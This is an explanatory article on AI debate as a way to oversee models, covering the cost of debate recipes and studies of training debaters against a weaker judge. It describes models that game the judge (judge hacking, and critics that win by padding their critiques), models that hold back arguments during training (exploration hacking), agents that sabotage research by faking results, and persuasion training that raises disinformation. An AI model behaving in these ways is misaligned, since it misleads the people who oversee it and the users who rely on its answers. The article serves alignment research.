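The unanswered point is useful because the winning side can ignore a serious objection even when every quotation is accurate. The last row is also useful to the developer. If debates hardly ever change the verdict over a hundred questions, the system can probably stop running them. If they often do, the developer still needs some questions with known answers to check whether the changes are improvements.

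### Counting the calls

The table compares the recipe with a direct answer and with one answer plus one critique. It leaves out the searches, which all three methods could use.

| Step | Direct answer | One answer plus one critique | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge's view before the debate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer or opening cases | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Criticism | 0 | 1 | 2 |
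| Verdict | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total for one claim | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Total for three claims | 3 | 9 | 22 |

The recipe takes eight calls per claim, the same as the Primer's debate, which has no verdict. It should be faster because the program can run both opening cases at once, then both critiques, then both judgments. But the calls are longer because most prompts include the sources. The debates run by He and colleagues used about 8,900 tokens and cost about a fifth of a cent per claim.

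One answer plus one critique is probably enough for the land claim. The water claim is better suited to the full recipe because the answer may depend on which crops and regions a study includes.

DebateCV saves calls by stopping debates early. With the trained moderator, about two-thirds of debates ended after one round. The recipe could likewise save calls by having the judge assess the opening cases in both orders and asking for critiques only if the two verdicts disagree. This takes six calls if the verdicts agree and ten if they don't, so it uses fewer calls on average than the full recipe if they agree on more than half of the claims.

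## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

The recipe in the last section only prompts its debaters. The 2018 proposal was to train them to win the judge's verdict. That could make a model more honest, or just better at persuading the judge. Experiments have found signs of both.

### How the training works

After each debate in Irving and colleagues' game, a training program makes the model more likely to write what it wrote on the winning side and less likely to write what it wrote on the losing side. The model then debates itself again, and the process repeats. The Go program AlphaZero improved in much the same way, with the rules of Go deciding who won. People can't read enough debates to train a model, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates.

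If lies usually lose, the model should learn to open with a true answer. Irving and colleagues hope that training will settle into an equilibrium in which both debaters are honest and neither could do better by changing strategy. But they also warn that two honest debaters might get out of practice at refuting lies and then start losing to an occasional dishonest one.

A more basic problem is that the reward depends on the judge's verdict, not on the truth. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The model wins 72 times. If it learned to write wrong answers so convincingly that the judge accepted 24 of them, it would win 87 times without solving any more problems. To win 87 times by solving more problems, with the judge's error rates unchanged, it would have to solve 95. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors is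 called judge hacking. Bob's job is to point out what is wrong with the wrong answers, so that judge hacking doesn't increase the model's reward.

### Training a solver and a critic on mathematics

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effects of training models to win debates in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts provide the reward.

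A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on competition mathematics in two roles. As Alice, it solves a problem, and as Bob, it criticizes Alice's solution. Both can reason privately before they write. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the critique and gives eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six favor Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

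The judge never changes during training. It can solve about 67 percent of the problems on its own, and the trained model starts slightly below that level but soon passes it. Kenton and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect companies to use existing models to judge the training of stronger ones.

The researchers compared debate with a one-player baseline, in which the same judge reads Alice's solution without a critique. A third version replaced the judge with the answer key, to show roughly how much Alice could improve with perfect feedback. In the other two versions, they used the answer key only for measurement.

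To measure the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects. FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. An MCC of 1 means that every verdict is correct, and 0 means that the verdicts have no relation to the truth. For the invented example above:

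| | Before judge hacking | After judge hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 69% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Similarly, in the one-player baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Her accuracy rose for a while and then dropped. When Bob also played, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy leveled off instead of dropping.

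| Source of the reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Holds |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levels off |

The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45 percent

of the gap between training on the weaker judge's verdicts and training on true labels.

The two-point gain is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The comparison also uses only three baseline runs and four debate runs.

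However, comparing peaks makes the baseline look better than it would in practice. The researchers used the answer key to find each run's peak. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training and could easily end up with a model well past its best. With debate, the timing matters much less, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important than the higher peak.

Debate training is also slower. Only half of each batch trains Alice to solve problems, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable.

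### Limiting the critic

These results depend on a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and Bob soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor longer text. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues' summary of the work. So adding a critic moved the judge hacking from Alice to Bob. The researchers think this will probably happen in debate training unless something restrains the players.

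Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented it, with similar results. With a limit, though, Bob may not have room to explain a subtle error. He can say in 100 words that Alice forgot a case, but perhaps not show why a long argument fails. The judge may then accept a wrong solution that a fuller critique would have exposed.

Prompts were a poor way to restrain Bob. In one version, the researchers prompted him to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did so, but by the end he rarely conceded anything, since conceding earned no reward. He behaved the same way when prompted to make the strongest case against Alice. The reward could also override a bad instruction. When the researchers prompted Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. That is mildly reassuring, but a model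 that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be much harder to correct than one that had only been prompted to do so.

Teaching Bob to be both honest and persuasive was also hard. In a side experiment, the researchers trained Bob with the answer key. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent to learn from, or may change its verdict too rarely.

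Rebuttals add little to untrained debates, as an earlier section showed, and they also added little in training with the standard judge. But when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, letting Alice answer Bob's critique kept the judge more reliable than the critique alone did. Alice became nearly as accurate as she had with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

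None of this matters much if the user sees only Alice's first answer, which is how Kenton and colleagues intend people to use the trained model. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defense attorney, and would say the method was working even if Bob lied, as long as Alice's answers were right. In the Primer's recipe, however, the user reads the whole debate, so a model trained this way could give good answers but still be a bad choice for playing Bob.

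### Why other training experiments found something different

Another team trained the model Qwen3-30B at about the same time, also on mathematics and with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but judge hacking got worse because the critic won with spurious objections.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the problems. Qwen3 could already solve most of the other team's easier set, and judging the solutions was easy too. The other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave it something to learn. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and updated all of their model's parameters. Their explanation is plausible but untested. The two results may also be closer than they look, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic took over whenever they didn't limit its length. The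 other experiment also shows that a solver can keep improving even while the judge gets worse at recognizing its right answers, presumably because a right answer still had a better chance of being accepted than a wrong one.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, asked in 2026 whether the critic needs training at all. To avoid the expense of training, the group sampled many solutions and critiques from untrained models and selected the ones that did best with the judge. This is called best-of-n selection. If N solutions are ranked by the judge's score, with the best at rank N, the chance of selecting the one at rank r is

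(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2 percent chance of being chosen when n is 1 and an 18 percent chance when n is 10. Raising n therefore simulates more training, and the researchers could raise it separately for the solver and the critic. With rebuttals included, each question still took more than 52,000 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and cost about 500 dollars.

The main test used 28 questions, which included programming tasks, visual puzzles, and proofs in the formal language Lean. Without a critic, selecting the programs the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic undid this loss and also helped with proofs. A rebuttal improved results further on programs and puzzles but worsened them on proofs. Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy compared with using a critic that simply followed its prompt.

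Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that Bob has to train alongside Alice. When they used critics that didn't learn along with her, the results were no better than with no critic, and sometimes worse.

The most likely reason is that best-of-n selection treats each question separately, while training lets a model apply what it learned on one question to others. Judge hacking seems to carry over especially well. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model's ability to solve new problems suffered more than its ability to convince the judge about them. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all kinds of problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a solver that keeps learning would eventually find a way to fool the judge despite a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this, and that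 its solvers may not have been under enough pressure for a better critic to matter. Its critics also couldn't reason privately, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge was less likely to believe them.

### Training debaters who have assigned sides

An older experiment is closer to the debate between Alice and Bob about drugs. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. On each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and they trained it to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the model's answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts about earlier debates.

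After the debaters were trained to win, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate, although nobody had rewarded the debaters for accuracy. Training a lone consultant to be persuasive brought no such gain. The debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before training, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves.

The researchers also showed the arguments to a second judge, GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so what they had learned worked on both. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the judge used in training.

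Refutation again contributed little. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right this often:

| What the judge read | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants, scored separately | 72% |
| Two opposed consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate, with replies | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first row and the last come from hearing both sides, before anyone answers anyone.

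This result differs from Kenton and colleagues' in kind, not just in size. In the story debates, one debater always had to defend the wrong answer, so training could improve only the arguments and, through them, the judge's verdicts. In the mathematics experiment, Alice chose her own answer, so training could also improve the answer itself. The story experiment also hid evidence from the judge, and untrained debates have done best under that condition.

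### What a safety case would require

Developers might one day want to cite debate training as a reason to trust a model that is more capable than they are. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what they would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

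1. Training has made the model good at the debate game.
2. A model that is good at the game gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. That share doesn't grow once the model is in use.
4. The errors that remain can't add up to a disaster.

For the first claim, the developer needs evidence that the model isn't holding back. A model might avoid certain arguments, such as a good objection it is hiding from people, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. Kenton and colleagues found that their players stopped improving about 40 percent of the way through training, but this doesn't show whether the players had found the best strategies or got stuck on worse ones.

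The second claim requires a debate procedure in which obfuscated arguments don't win, and a judge without large systematic errors. Random errors average out over many debates, but a systematic error, such as a preference for long critiques, does not. For the debate procedure, Buhl and colleagues had the prover-estimator protocol in mind. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with it and didn't get truthful reasoning, but their models had only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

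To defend the third claim, the developer would keep running debates on the model's outputs and retraining it while it is in use. The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. If 1 percent of an agent's 1,000 actions are bad, that is about ten bad actions. Ten may be tolerable if sabotage would take 50 and the agent can't coordinate across sessions, but not if one bad action is enough.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. The 2026 results support part of the second claim, since debate kept a weak judge reliable for longer. But the sketch explicitly excludes questions that involve value judgments, which include most policy questions.

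### Training on questions without an answer key

The encouraging reinforcement-learning results all come from mathematics, where researchers could use an answer key to tell when the model was misleading the judge. A developer could run the same training on "Should marijuana be legalized?", because the training needs only the judge's verdicts. But the developer would see only the reward out of the last three rows in the table about judge hacking, and its rise from 0.72 to 0.87 would look like success.

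The judge's task would be harder too. Kenton and colleagues expect that a model judge will have much more difficulty telling sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments when no objective answer exists. On a question of value, Bob may have no error to expose. If the judge cares more about personal freedom than about public health, Alice will win more often by favoring legalization, and training will teach her to do so. Users see only her first answer, so they would all get one that reflects the judge's priorities but is presented as having survived criticism.

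Two studies of political persuasion are a further reason for caution, although neither tested a debate before a judge. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) optimized models to win over simulated audiences. In simulated elections, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and models became misleading even when they were told to stay truthful. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Further training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate. An opponent who checks those claims might prevent this, but nobody has shown that on political questions.

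Some checks can partly replace an answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth. Arnesen and colleagues compare two judges, which also requires no labels. If a debater's win rate rises with the judge used to train it but not with other judges, it has probably learned that judge's weaknesses. Both checks fail when all the judges share a bias, and models with similar training may well share one.

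A developer could also mix in factual questions that have answers, such as whether marijuana arrests fell in a particular state after legalization, and track the judge's MCC on those. If the MCC fell, that would be a good reason to stop training. A stable MCC would show that the judge still answers factual questions as accurately as before, but the model could meanwhile be learning which values the judge prefers.

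Assigned positions seem safer for a system that shows users both sides, because a model that has to argue for and against legalization equally often can't get more reward by adopting the judge's opinion. The 2024 experiment gives some hope that such training leads debaters to quote more evidence. But those debaters had a story to quote from and a program that marked genuine quotations. Training without a similar check might just as easily reward invented evidence.
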